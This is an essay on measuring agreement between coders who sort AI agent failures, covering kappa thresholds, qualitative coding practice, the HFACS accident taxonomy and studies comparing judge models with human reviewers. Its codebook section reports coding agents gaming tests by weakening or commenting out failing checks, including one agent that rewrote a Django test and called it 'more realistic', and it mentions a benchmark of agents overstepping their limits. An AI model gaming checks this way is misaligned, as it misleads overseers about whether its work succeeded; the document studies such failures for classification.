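Papers often describe kappa values using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Moons and Vandervieren count more than 92,000 citations of the article.

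Klaus Krippendorff set a stricter standard, asking for at least 0.80 and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The common category, at 0.70, has "substantial" agreement on one scale but supports only tentative conclusions on the other. Standards also change within a field. Boberg and colleagues note that psychiatrists came to call "good" some values they would have found unsatisfactory in the 1970s.

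None of these cut-offs is based on the consequences of coding errors, and none adjusts for how common a category is. The coders who were right 90% of the time would have "substantial" agreement on a category that applied to half the failures and "fair" agreement on one that applied to 5%. Switching statistics can also change the label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), two raters' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

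Agreement should be judged against a threshold rather than by its statistical significance, which only rules out pure chance. The University of York notes include a study in which ten therapists classified 40 statements from family discussions as those of an "adult", a "parent" or a "child". Their kappa of 0.43 was highly significant (p < 0.001), but they disagreed a great deal.

It is more useful to judge kappa by what the labels are for. In the rare-failure example, where kappa is 0.31, coder A finds the failure in 13% of cases and coder B in 12%. That kappa may be tolerable if the only aim is to report a rate, because the two rates are close, although the closeness could be luck. It is too low if the aim is to give an engineer a set of examples to fix, because the coders have produced two largely different sets.

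### Changing the number without changing the categories

Agreement between the people who wrote a codebook is a poor guide to how well strangers would agree using only the text, because the writers remember the cases they argued about and share understandings that they never wrote down. Strangers can also agree because they were given the same cue. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), two rounds of reviewers judged whether a model had noticed a key detail in a maths problem and then dropped or misused it. Their kappa was 0.659. Reviewers in both rounds had seen the same illustrative example, and Beesetty acknowledges that it may have led them to the same narrow reading.

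Kappa can also rise if coders discuss their disagreements before it is calculated. Suppose the coders of the common category discuss their 15 disagreements and settle ten, five as "yes" and five as "no". Observed agreement rises to 0.95 and kappa from 0.70 to 0.90. The final labels may well be better, but the 0.90 no longer measures independent coding. The annotators for *Move Fast and Mend Things* also resolved their differences by discussion, but the study reports their agreement before the discussion.

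Coarser categories usually raise kappa. In Landis and Koch's example, neurologists sorted 149 patients in Winnipeg into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis, with a kappa of 0.208. Merging the first two classes and the last two raised it to 0.408 for the same judgements. Similarly, a taxonomy that groups fourteen failure modes into three divisions can have a good kappa for the divisions and a poor one for the modes, so kappa should be calculated at the level people will use.

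Merging categories doesn't always raise kappa, because it raises expected agreement as well as raw agreement. The University of York notes describe a survey in which children answered a question about coughing once on paper and once in an interview. Combining "no" with "don't know" raised raw agreement from 73% to 78% but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39. Kappa tends to rise when the merged categories are the ones that coders confuse with each other.

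The choice of cases can affect kappa as much as the choice of categories. When Beesetty compared reviewers' labels with a judge model's, kappa was 0.280 in an interim sample of six languages and 0.093 in the full sample of eleven. The six languages that came back first were those in which the models under study had performed best. Researchers can also raise kappa by selecting failures so that every category is well represented. In the York model, if coders are right 90% of the time, kappa rises from 0.25 to 0.64 when researchers increase a category's share of the sample from 5% to 50%.

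Leaving out hard cases has a similar effect. Beesetty's 0.659 excludes 21 of 142 items that the second-round reviewers had marked "unclear". Counting them as "no" gives 0.650, and counting them as "yes" gives 0.467. Neither choice is obviously right, so it makes sense to report the range.

Finally, a small sample can give almost any result. The University of York notes give an approximate standard error for Cohen's kappa, where n is the number of failures:

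SE = √[Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of kappa. Suppose two coders label 40 failures, both say "yes" to 18 and "no" to 16, and each says "yes" alone to 3. Po is 0.85, Pe is 0.501 and kappa is 0.70, as for the common category. The standard error is 0.113, so the interval is 0.48 to 0.92, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect". With 100 failures in the same proportions, it would be 0.56 to 0.84. Even with 100 failures, the interval for the rare category runs from about zero to 0.63.

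The formula applies to Cohen's kappa for two coders and is unsafe when there are only about five agreements or disagreements. Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that researchers have often built confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa from a variance formula that is invalid for that purpose. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic each time. Moons and Vandervieren did this 10,000 times for three teachers' marking of six exam answers. The original kappa was 0.692, which is nominally "substantial", but they could be 95% confident only that agreement was at least "fair". If one trace contributes several failures, the bootstrap should draw whole traces, because failures from the same trace are not independent.

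### What agreement can't establish

The formulas above don't depend on what the labels mean, so coders who sorted failed runs by day of the week could still reach a kappa of 1.

Poor agreement, on the other hand, does limit what a category can be good for. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that measurement error weakens the correlation between two variables in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

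Reliability here is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. For yes/no labels from two coders who say "yes" about equally often, this correlation is almost exactly kappa. If the true correlation between a failure's category and whether a retry fixes the run were 0.50, and we measured the outcome without error, we'd expect to observe a correlation of 0.50 × √0.70 = 0.42 for the common category, whose reliability is 0.70, and 0.28 for the rare one, whose reliability is 0.31. Even with a perfect true correlation, the observed one would average at most 0.84 for the common category and 0.56 for the rare one.

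When agreement is low, a weak correlation with outcomes may therefore mean either that the category is useless or that the labels are too noisy to show its use. Adding coders helps to distinguish the two. If one coder's labels have a reliability of 0.31, the average of three coders' labels has a reliability of about 0.57, which raises the maximum correlation from 0.56 to 0.76.

These calculations assume that coders make their mistakes independently. If both coders take an agent's confident tone as evidence that it checked its work, they will agree more often, but their labels won't predict anything better. Kappa then overstates the reliability of the labels, and the true ceiling is lower than the calculated one.

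## What do qualitative researchers require of a coding scheme?

If a codebook has no rule for an odd case, coders have to guess, and two coders can make the same wrong guess. Qualitative researchers, who analyse interviews, documents and other non-numerical material, write such rules in a fairly standard sequence of steps. They disagree sharply about whether to measure agreement between coders afterwards.

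### From first reading to fresh material

The work starts with open coding, in which researchers read the material without fixed categories and attach a short description to whatever seems relevant. For their study of failed software fixes, Liu and colleagues had two doctoral students separately read 50 traces from one coding agent, OpenHands, and group the recurring failures. The students then met to merge overlapping groups and clarify vague ones. This took about 100 person-hours and produced nine preliminary categories.

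Alongside open coding, researchers practise constant comparison, which means checking each new case against the ones already under the same label. It comes from grounded theory, Glaser and Strauss's method for building theory from data. Suppose a researcher has filed several runs under "keeps editing the same file". In the next run the agent edits one file ten times, but each edit makes another test pass. Comparing this run with the earlier ones, the researcher sees that the problem in those was repetition without progress, and narrows the label to match.

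The researcher then writes a codebook entry for each category, with a definition, rules for when it applies and when it doesn't, and examples, including borderline ones. Exclusion rules matter most when two categories are close. Liu and colleagues divide agents that follow a misleading bug report into those that edit the wrong part of the code and those that write a flawed patch. The categories belong to different stages of the work, but an edit in the wrong place is usually a flawed patch too, so coders need a rule such as "use the patch category only if the agent edited the right place".

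Another of their categories, "validation retreat", covers agents that change a failing test when they should be fixing the code. A full entry for it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Weakens a test to make it pass |
| Definition | After a test fails, the agent changes the test or its setup so that it passes, and leaves the fault in the code. |
| Apply when | The trace contains a failing test, a later edit that makes the test easier to pass, and no later repair of the fault. |
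| Do not apply when | The agent misreads a failure as a pass; writes a test that was too weak from the start; or hides the error inside the program, for instance by catching and ignoring it. Each of these has its own category. |
| Clear example | A patch fails a test. The agent comments out the failing check, runs the test again and submits the patch. |
| Borderline: apply | The agent rewrites the failing test and explains that the new version is more realistic, but nothing in the task supports this. |
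| Borderline: do not apply | The task is to make a function return a list instead of a single value, and the agent updates an old test that still expects a single value. |
| Counting | Once per run, at the first such edit. |

The "more realistic" case is modelled on a run in which an agent's patch to Django, a web framework, failed its tests. The agent rewrote the test script, arguing that the change would "better match real Django usage". Under the table's ruling, coders check whether the task supports the change and disregard the agent's justification.

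Some codebooks tie each category to specific evidence. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean accidents, lists typical findings from investigation reports under each category and marks a category as present if a report explicitly names at least one of them as a cause or contributing factor. A rule like this is easy to follow, but it misses any cause the investigators didn't write down.

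The next step is pilot coding, in which coders separately try the draft on a small batch and the team uses their disagreements to revise it. The revised draft should then be tested on fresh material, because coders would remember how they had settled the cases in the old batch. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, did something similar to decide which papers in their review of human-computer interaction research were mainly qualitative. Two of them agreed on all of the first 30 papers, then coded another 70 and disagreed on seven, for a kappa of 0.849. After settling the seven, they divided the remaining papers between them.

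Revision can also make a category worse. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes a scheme for classifying errors in surgical deaths that was refined after a first pilot, then applied to 430 further cases. Kappa rose on five of six measures, including the overall figure. It fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for situational awareness, though that drop could be partly chance.

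### The dispute over reliability figures

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue for a numerical measure of reliability in content analysis, where researchers turn text or images into data by sorting them into categories. If other people following the same instructions would have sorted the material differently, the results depend partly on who did the coding. Hayes and Krippendorff therefore want evidence that independent coders agree before they trust any conclusion drawn from the data.

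Qualitative researchers also set conditions for a fair test of agreement between coders. Coders must follow the same instructions and work independently. The items must be independent of one another and roughly a random sample of the material, and other researchers should be able to find similar coders elsewhere. The inventors of a taxonomy fail this last condition, and *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* warns that reporting a statistic for their agreement risks an "illusion of rigor".

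Hayes and Krippendorff also show how to check whether an alpha meets a required minimum. In their example, five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's prospects, and alpha across 40 articles was 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the data and estimated about a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The ratings therefore meet a minimum of 0.70 but probably not 0.80.

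Braun and Clarke argue in *One size fits all?* that reliability figures suit only some kinds of qualitative research. They divide thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning, into three groups. In "coding reliability" approaches, several coders apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement. In "codebook" approaches, researchers also use a structured list of codes, often for applied work with a deadline, but don't usually judge quality by agreement. In reflexive thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, researchers use no codebook, and one person can do the whole analysis.

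Braun and Clarke's best argument is that researchers contribute their own experience to the analysis. They describe a study of foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong in which one researcher, Ho, used his experience of hiring helpers and working as a junior nurse to consider what participants had left unsaid. A second coder without that background might well have missed it. Disagreement between the two wouldn't show that Ho was wrong, and a codebook simple enough for both to apply identically might have excluded what he noticed. Braun and Clarke therefore call it "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" to demand coding reliability in reflexive analysis.

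This is a good defence of interpretations, but it doesn't extend to counts. If a researcher reported that 40% of helpers had expressed resentment, readers could reasonably ask whether anyone else would have got 40%.

McDonald and colleagues make a similar distinction. They see a strong case for reporting a reliability figure when findings depend on frequency counts, and consider one useful when several coders divide a large dataset or when other researchers may reuse the codebook. They see little point in one when codes are only a step towards broader themes, or when a single researcher has spent years in the setting. Of the 251 qualitative papers in their review that described their analysis, 139 mentioned some way of reaching agreement, but only 32 reported a reliability figure.

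They also exempt easy coding, and suggest that yes-or-no coding probably needs only one coder. That is reasonable for their example, checking whether a paper reported a particular practice. But "did the agent deviate from its goal?" is also a yes-or-no question, and two careful coders can easily answer it differently. The exemption should depend on how much interpretation the question requires.

Whether a failure taxonomy needs an agreement figure depends on what people do with the categories. An engineer who reads 50 traces and argues that agents trust their own earlier output too much is offering an interpretation, which readers can judge from the traces she quotes. It could be valuable even if nobody else would have sorted the traces as she did. If she writes that such trust causes 30% of failures, or that a new model has halved the rate, she needs to show that other coders would get similar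 numbers. Liu and colleagues report rates, such as that 51.3% of the issues one tool failed to resolve involved an error in locating the fault. They also report kappas of 0.72 to 0.77 between pairs of annotators.

### Grounded theory and kappa in one paper

Grounded theorists rarely need a reliability figure because they treat codes as an interim product and test the resulting theory by looking for further cases that might extend or contradict it, as McDonald and colleagues explain. Even so, six of the 44 papers they reviewed that invoked grounded theory also reported a reliability figure.

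Researchers can use grounded theory and also report kappa, but the two procedures have conflicting requirements. While building a theory, researchers look for surprising cases and change the categories in response. To calculate a meaningful kappa, they need fixed definitions and a nearly random sample. A paper that cites grounded theory and reports kappa should therefore state when the categories stopped changing, which version the coders used, who the coders were, and how the researchers picked the cases. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the kappa describes the finished taxonomy or the discussions that led to it.

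The study by Liu and colleagues shows the difficulty of combining open coding, a claim of theoretical saturation and kappa. Four annotators coded 150 failed cases, two to each case, and two of the four had written the first codebook. During this coding, any annotator could propose a new label or a changed definition, and the team reviewed proposals as they arrived, so definitions could have shifted between the first case and the last.

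The kappas are evidence that this team labelled its cases fairly consistently. They don't measure how well two newcomers would agree using only the final codebook, but testing that wouldn't take very much work. The 150 cases took about 620 person-hours, including discussion, so another 40 at the same pace would take about 165.

### Evidence other than a coefficient

Many teams rely on negotiated agreement, in which coders discuss each disagreement until they settle on a label. In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of the US Veterans Affairs health system, three researchers coded the first 30 incident investigations together. Once they agreed consistently, one of them coded the rest and asked for help with difficult cases.

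They give two reasons for this approach. The first is that they couldn't calculate a reliability figure because the categories were not mutually exclusive. This is a weak reason, since researchers can calculate kappa for each category separately. The second is that discussion between clinicians, safety experts and computing specialists identifies high-risk areas better than independent coding does. This is more persuasive if the aim is to find problems. However, discussion can favour whoever is most senior or most stubborn, and readers can't tell from the final labels who gave way.

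An audit trail is a dated record of each change to the codebook, the case that prompted it and the team's reasons, ideally kept with each coder's original labels. An outsider can use it to check whether the team narrowed a category for a good reason or just to exclude an awkward case.

Researchers can also search for negative cases, which contradict their explanation. If they think ignoring error messages causes agents to get stuck in loops, they should look for runs in which the agent responded sensibly to the message and looped anyway, and for runs in which it ignored the message and still succeeded. They will find the second kind only if they collect successful runs as well as failed ones.

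In the 1980s Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed four criteria of trustworthiness, which many qualitative researchers now use in place of reliability and validity. Credibility means that the account fits the material, and researchers support it with a serious search for negative cases. Transferability means that readers know enough about the setting to judge whether the findings apply to their own. For a failure taxonomy, the setting includes the models, tools and tasks. Dependability means that an outsider can follow the process, and confirmability means that an outsider can trace the conclusions to the data. An audit trail is evidence for both.

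Researchers often check credibility by asking participants whether the findings seem accurate to them. This doesn't work well for AI agents, because a model asked why it failed will write a new explanation that may have little to do with the cause. It is probably better to ask the engineers who maintain the system.

All these practices make an interpretation easier to check, but they don't show how much a reported failure rate would change if different people did the coding.

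### A classification of accidents

Accident investigators have been testing the reliability of a failure taxonomy called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) since the 1990s. It sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels: the operator's unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and the organisation. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed HFACS for US military aviation, and investigators have since used it for railways, mines and hospitals.

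Coders agreed well in early tests of HFACS. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) reports that pairs of coders had kappas of 0.65 to 0.70 in the first tests and 0.93 to 0.95 in later ones, probably because the developers kept improving the definitions. In the developers' largest test, five coders classified more than 6,000 causes of general aviation accidents with an average kappa of 0.72. *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery* (Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues) reports kappas of 0.635 and 0.642 for three trained analysts who classified observations from heart operations.

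Other researchers got much worse results. In a 2010 study by Olsen and Shorrock that Ergai describes, 11 Australian military air traffic controllers used a local version of HFACS on two incident reports. They agreed 39.9% of the time on the category and 19.8% on the finer subcategory. Four people also classified five reports twice, between four and 20 months apart, and chose the same category as before only 36% to 46% of the time.

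Those controllers had to find the causes in each report before classifying them, so some of their disagreement may have been about what counted as a cause. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), the researcher identified the causes in advance. Ergai reports that agreement on the category was still only 36.1% among four controllers and 34.5% among three human-factors specialists, so expertise in human error didn't help. But both groups had taught themselves the system from a workbook, so better training might have raised agreement.

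*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. It found higher reliability where coders had more training and where users had changed the framework less. Two of its three authors developed the system.

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that eight of the 14 papers hadn't specifically examined reliability, and that five of the other six had found the system unreliable. He said the review had misrepresented three of them by relying on their overall agreement. Coders in those three studies used a US military version with about 150 subcategories. They agreed mostly when rejecting subcategories that plainly didn't apply to the accident, and much less about the causes themselves.

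Shappell replied that the extra subcategories were not part of HFACS and that the military should have reduced their number. This fairly defends the original framework against the three military studies, but it doesn't explain the low agreement on main categories in the 2011 study. According to Burnham, the Air Force had already stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in 2015 because the military version was unreliable.

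In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) tested the original framework under favourable conditions. After a two-day course, 125 safety professionals classified 95 causes, five for each category, that the researchers had already extracted from accident reports. Agreement was acceptable overall and on each of the four levels, so the researchers describe the taxonomy as reliable.

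But five of the 19 categories fell below Ergai's threshold, including three of the four that cover supervision. Coders could recognise a failure of supervision but often disagreed about what kind it was, and a company would need to know the kind to correct it.

*Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010) recommends that organisations test a scheme's reliability and validity with its intended users before they adopt it widely. The intended user of an AI failure taxonomy is often a judge model.

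## Do people and language models agree when they sort AI failures?

Large studies often have a judge model sort the failures because labelling them by hand is slow. Liu and colleagues spent hundreds of hours labelling 150 cases. To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same failures and calculate kappa between the two sets of labels. In studies from 2026, kappa ranges from below zero to above 0.9, and it can vary almost as much within one study. Beesetty went furthest in tracing a low kappa to its cause, in a study of maths errors published in November 2026.

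### The Compositional Collapse study

Beesetty wanted to measure a failure mode called Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem but later drops or misapplies it. For example, a model might write that a rate changes partway through and then keep using the old rate. Missing the change entirely would belong in a different category, as would making only an arithmetic error.

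Twelve models attempted 22 word problems, each in nine of eleven languages. The 22 problems were eight problems repeated with different numbers. After Beesetty excluded 60 records spoiled by software faults, 2,316 solutions remained, and 1,546 of them were wrong.

One judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every solution with the question and the correct answer. It recorded whether the final answer was right and quoted any evidence it found of Collapse, Reasoning Drift or Format Instability. In Reasoning Drift, the early steps are correct and a later error carries through the rest. In Format Instability, the model breaks a required layout. Wrong solutions with no evidence of any of the three went into a residual category. By the judge's labels, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

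Native speakers, one per language, then reviewed 179 of the solutions. They saw the same question, correct answer and solution as the judge, but not the judge's labels or the category's name. They decided whether the final answer was right and, if it wasn't, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

The reviewers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was right, with a kappa of 0.932. All four disagreements involved solutions that had lost some of their text. They agreed about Collapse for only 72 of the 142 solutions that the reviewers considered wrong, with a kappa of 0.093.

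Raw agreement was only 50.7%, when chance alone would have produced 45.7%, so rarity can't explain the low kappa. The judge found Collapse more often than the reviewers did, in 94 of the 142 solutions compared with their 52, but it also missed 14 of those 52. If its 94 had included all 52, kappa would have been 0.46.

### A bad category or a bad judge?

A kappa of 0.093 between the judge and the reviewers has two possible explanations. The category may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently, in which case it needs a new definition. Or the judge may be misapplying a usable category, in which case the judge needs better instructions. The judge and the reviewers would disagree in either case, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Comparing two people can, because they should also disagree if the category is too vague.

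Beesetty therefore had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 solutions, without seeing the earlier labels. The two rounds of reviewers agreed with each other fairly well, but neither agreed with the judge. Beesetty then reran the same judge model, replacing its original prompt with the reviewers' exact instructions.

| Coders compared | Solutions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First-round and second-round reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
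| First-round reviewers and judge, original prompt | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second-round reviewers and judge, original prompt | 121 | 0.094 |
| First-round reviewers and judge, reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second-round reviewers and judge, reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with original prompt and judge with reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

With the reviewers' instructions, the judge agreed with people much better than it agreed with its own earlier labels. It found Collapse in 44.3% of the solutions, close to the 40.5% to 42.1% that people found. These results cover only 106 of the 121 solutions because the judge answered "unclear" on the other 15, which were probably harder. But with the original prompt, the judge's agreement with the second-round reviewers on the same 106 was only 0.147, so easier cases don't explain the improvement.

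The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The judge's definition covered details that a model "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' covered only details it noticed. The judge had to look for evidence of every failure mode in every solution, whereas the reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about solutions they already considered wrong. Only the reviewers had an example. The judge was told to grade against the supplied answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so we don't know which mattered.

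The experiment is good evidence that the original prompt was at fault, but weaker evidence that the category is valid, because both rounds of reviewers and the rerun judge had the same example, and nobody had an independent record of which solutions contained the failure.

Without the second round, Beesetty would have blamed the category for the low kappa. Researchers who have only one person check their judge risk making the same mistake.

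### A faulty question that looked like a faulty model

Beesetty also asked why the judge had found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first-round reviewers did. Nearly all of the excess came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Bengali and Telugu appeared in only one part of the test, which used two versions of a single problem about spotted puppies.

In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", so his 702 puppies count as spotted and the correct answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots". A careful reader of either would count only the other 99 puppies as spotted and answer 11%, the answer given in the Bengali solutions. None of the twelve models answered 89% in either language.

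The judge compared these solutions with the official answer and recorded Collapse in 27 of 32. Reviewers recorded it in 4 in the first round and 8 in the second. One second-round reviewer commented, unprompted, that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned".

Outside this part of the test, the judge found Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers did, but kappa rose only from 0.093 to 0.180. The puppy problem accounts for much of the difference in rates, but the judge and the reviewers still disagreed about which solutions had the failure.

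Beesetty had screened the translations with a program that compared the numbers in each version. The program caught a Chinese translation in which every apartment was vacant instead of eight in each complex, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. It couldn't catch the missing spots because the number 13 was still in the translation.

Every category in this taxonomy described something wrong with the model's solution. A coder who suspected that the question was faulty had nowhere to record that, so coders could fit every failure in the corpus into the taxonomy and still attribute the translator's mistakes to models. A category for faulty tasks would at least give coders a reason to check the questions for errors.

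### How the order of the checks chose the result

The judge found evidence of more than one failure mode in 775 of the 1,546 failed solutions (50.1%), and in 761 of those the pair was Collapse and Drift. To give each failure a single label, a program checked the modes in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and stopped at the first one with any evidence.

When Beesetty moved Drift to the front of the checking order and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders of the three failure modes, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%, and each had the largest share in three orders. The original finding that Collapse dominates everywhere was therefore mostly a result of checking for it first. Measuring agreement between coders would not have revealed this if they had all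 followed the same order.

Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge, was the only model whose most common label stayed the same after the change. Only 10.9% of its failures showed evidence for more than one category, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. Beesetty's design can't establish whether Sonnet 5's mistakes are really easier to classify or whether the judge reads its own solutions differently.

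Beesetty withdrew the claim about dominance and instead reported the share of each model's failures that show any evidence of Collapse, which ranges from 50.0% to 90.2%. These shares don't depend on the order of the checks, but they still depend on the original prompt, and people did not reproduce the labels it gave.

Other taxonomies use similar rules. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed tool-using runs into seven modes and gives each run the first label whose rule applies. The first rule covers runs that hit the turn limit, so a run that made an invalid call, failed to recover and then ran out of turns gets that label, even though the third label, "rejected and stuck", might describe it better. Anyone with the data can rerun such a classifier with the rules in a different order, with almost no effort.

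Beesetty treats the wider lesson as a hypothesis, since the study covers only school-level maths, one invented category and one original judge prompt. Each language had one reviewer per round, so we can't tell whether a reviewer was strict or the models wrote worse solutions in that language. Beesetty was also the first-round reviewer for Telugu. Disagreement about individual solutions doesn't prove that the comparison between models is wrong, because two coders can pick different solutions and still rank the models alike. Testing whether they do would take many more than 179 solutions.

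### What the coder has to find

In other studies, too, judge models agree best with people about events plainly visible in the trace. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge model and human annotators agreed closely on whether an agent had met each of several stated subgoals (kappa 0.84 to 0.92). *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares judge models with human annotators on coding agents that overstep their limits. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with the annotators on file reading but 0.37 on whether the agent had followed its instructions.

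The same judge's kappa was slightly below zero for two other categories, damage to the system's settings and exhaustion of its resources. Agents rarely did either, so a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa that low. The judge's average kappa of 0.30 across the four categories doesn't describe any of them well, except perhaps instruction-following.

A low kappa can mean that a category is ambiguous or that one answer is rare, and it can be hard to tell which. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) used two judge models to label 360 runs by teams of robots. The models agreed well about how information had passed between the robots. On "wrong reasoning" they agreed 80% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of deciding whether a robot combined its evidence incorrectly. That is plausible, but the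 two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, so one answer must have been much more common than the other. Two people also labelled 12 of the runs, which is too few to settle the matter.

People have trouble with interpretive categories as well. For *Repair or Resample?*, three people labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.811 on what type of node had failed and 0.374 on whether the system had repeated itself or stalled. Repetition is easy to see, but the coders also had to decide when it had stopped being useful. The final review added 123 category labels, 86 of them for repetition or stalling, so the coders seem mainly to have overlooked that category. The researchers responded by writing an explicit rule for it.

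A category can be observable and still produce poor agreement if coders have to search a long text for it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two agents half the information each for a puzzle and let them discuss it. A judge model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each conversation:

- Grounding: can every claim be traced to information that one of the agents had stated?
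- Querying: did either agent ask the other for a specific fact?
- Integration: did a message combining both halves come before the decisive claim?
- Re-derivation: did the agent receiving the answer work it out again before the pair finished?

Four experts answered the same questions for 100 conversations, half of them failures. They worked from a shared guideline with examples, and they didn't know the model, the score or the judge's labels.

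| Question | Kappa among the four experts | Kappa between the judge and the experts' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.398 | 0.707 |
| Querying | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| Integration | 0.694 | 0.725 |
| Re-derivation | 0.567 | 0.508 |

The experts agreed least on grounding, although it looks like the most factual of the four questions. To answer "yes", an expert had to check every value in a long conversation, and missing one invented value would change the answer. For querying or integration, the expert only had to find one message. A codebook could make grounding easier to apply by asking only about the values used in the final answer, but the question would then measure something narrower.

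The judge's 0.707 on grounding doesn't mean that it was more reliable than an expert, because it was scored against the average of four experts' labels. That average has a reliability of about 0.73, compared with 0.40 for one expert's labels. A fair comparison would take each expert in turn and score both that expert and the judge against the majority of the other three.

### What a high figure can conceal

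Human–human and human–model kappas measure different things, even for the same taxonomy. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and 397 from academic papers into 65 types. The main coder was a software engineer with five years' experience, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, labelled the full dataset as a check. Kappa between the two was 0.81 for the GitHub failures and 0.72 for those from papers.

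A second coder, with 14 years' experience in computer science, then labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from papers. This coder had practised on other cases and saw neither the earlier labels nor the model's. Agreement with the main coder was 0.65 on the GitHub failures and again 0.72 on those from papers. On the GitHub failures, the main coder therefore agreed more with the model than with the second coder.

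The samples differ, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers also used keyword matches and a language model to suggest labels, which may have contributed. If the engineer saw those suggestions before choosing, the 0.81 partly measures how often a person accepts a suggestion. Li and colleagues call the human–model figures auxiliary and report the human check separately. The 0.65 and 0.72 are better evidence of whether another team could apply the 65 types.

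Coders reached those figures after practicing in a pilot, where kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because they read the finer categories differently and disagreed about borderline cases. Li and colleagues then refined the codebook and its boundary rules before the main coding. The pilot may be a better guide to how consistently people would apply the category names without training.

Shared instructions don't help much with failures that the instructions barely describe. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), one of the researchers and a judge model used the same rubric and material to sort 50 changed answers into loss of coherence, failure to retrieve, and "other". They agreed on 39, for a kappa of 0.633. They agreed on only two of the ten answers that either had called "other", and leaving those ten out raises kappa to 0.851. The higher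 figure is relevant because the study relies on the distinction between the two named modes, but someone sorting new answers can't know in advance which ones to leave out.

Good agreement between people also doesn't carry over to a judge that applies their categories. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Two people with research backgrounds in language processing sorted 300 solutions into six categories with a kappa of 0.906. They disagreed on 21 solutions, each time about whether a correct answer had enough reasoning behind it. Their kappa was 1 on each of the four categories for wrong answers.

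A judge model then labelled 30,000 solutions. Oladri and colleagues compared two judge passes on 600 other solutions. The passes agreed on 90.3% of the solutions labelled as having no failure, but on only 1 of 13 labelled "overcounting" and none of 36 labelled "confidence snowballing", in which a single early error carries through otherwise correct reasoning. To find confidence snowballing, a judge has to locate the first mistake and then confirm that everything after it follows.

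This matters because one of the study's main findings concerns that category. In the smallest model, confidence snowballing fell from 15.8% of wrong answers to nearly zero after the strongest quantization. Oladri and colleagues say they have less confidence in the category because the judges disagreed. The perfect human kappa shows that two people could recognise the failure, but the 15.8% figure didn't come from their labels. It would be safer not to rely on the finding until people have labelled a sample from before and after quantization.

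### When models check models

Agreement between two judge models is easy to measure, but it can come from a shared mistake. In Beesetty's study, a second judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used the original prompt on the same solutions. Its kappa was 0.333 with the first judge and below 0.1 with either round of human reviewers. The shared prompt is an obvious possible reason the models agreed more with each other than with the people. But a third model, Qwen2.5-32b, found Collapse in only 13.2% of the solutions and agreed with neither the other models nor the reviewers, so models given the same prompt can still sort solutions differently.

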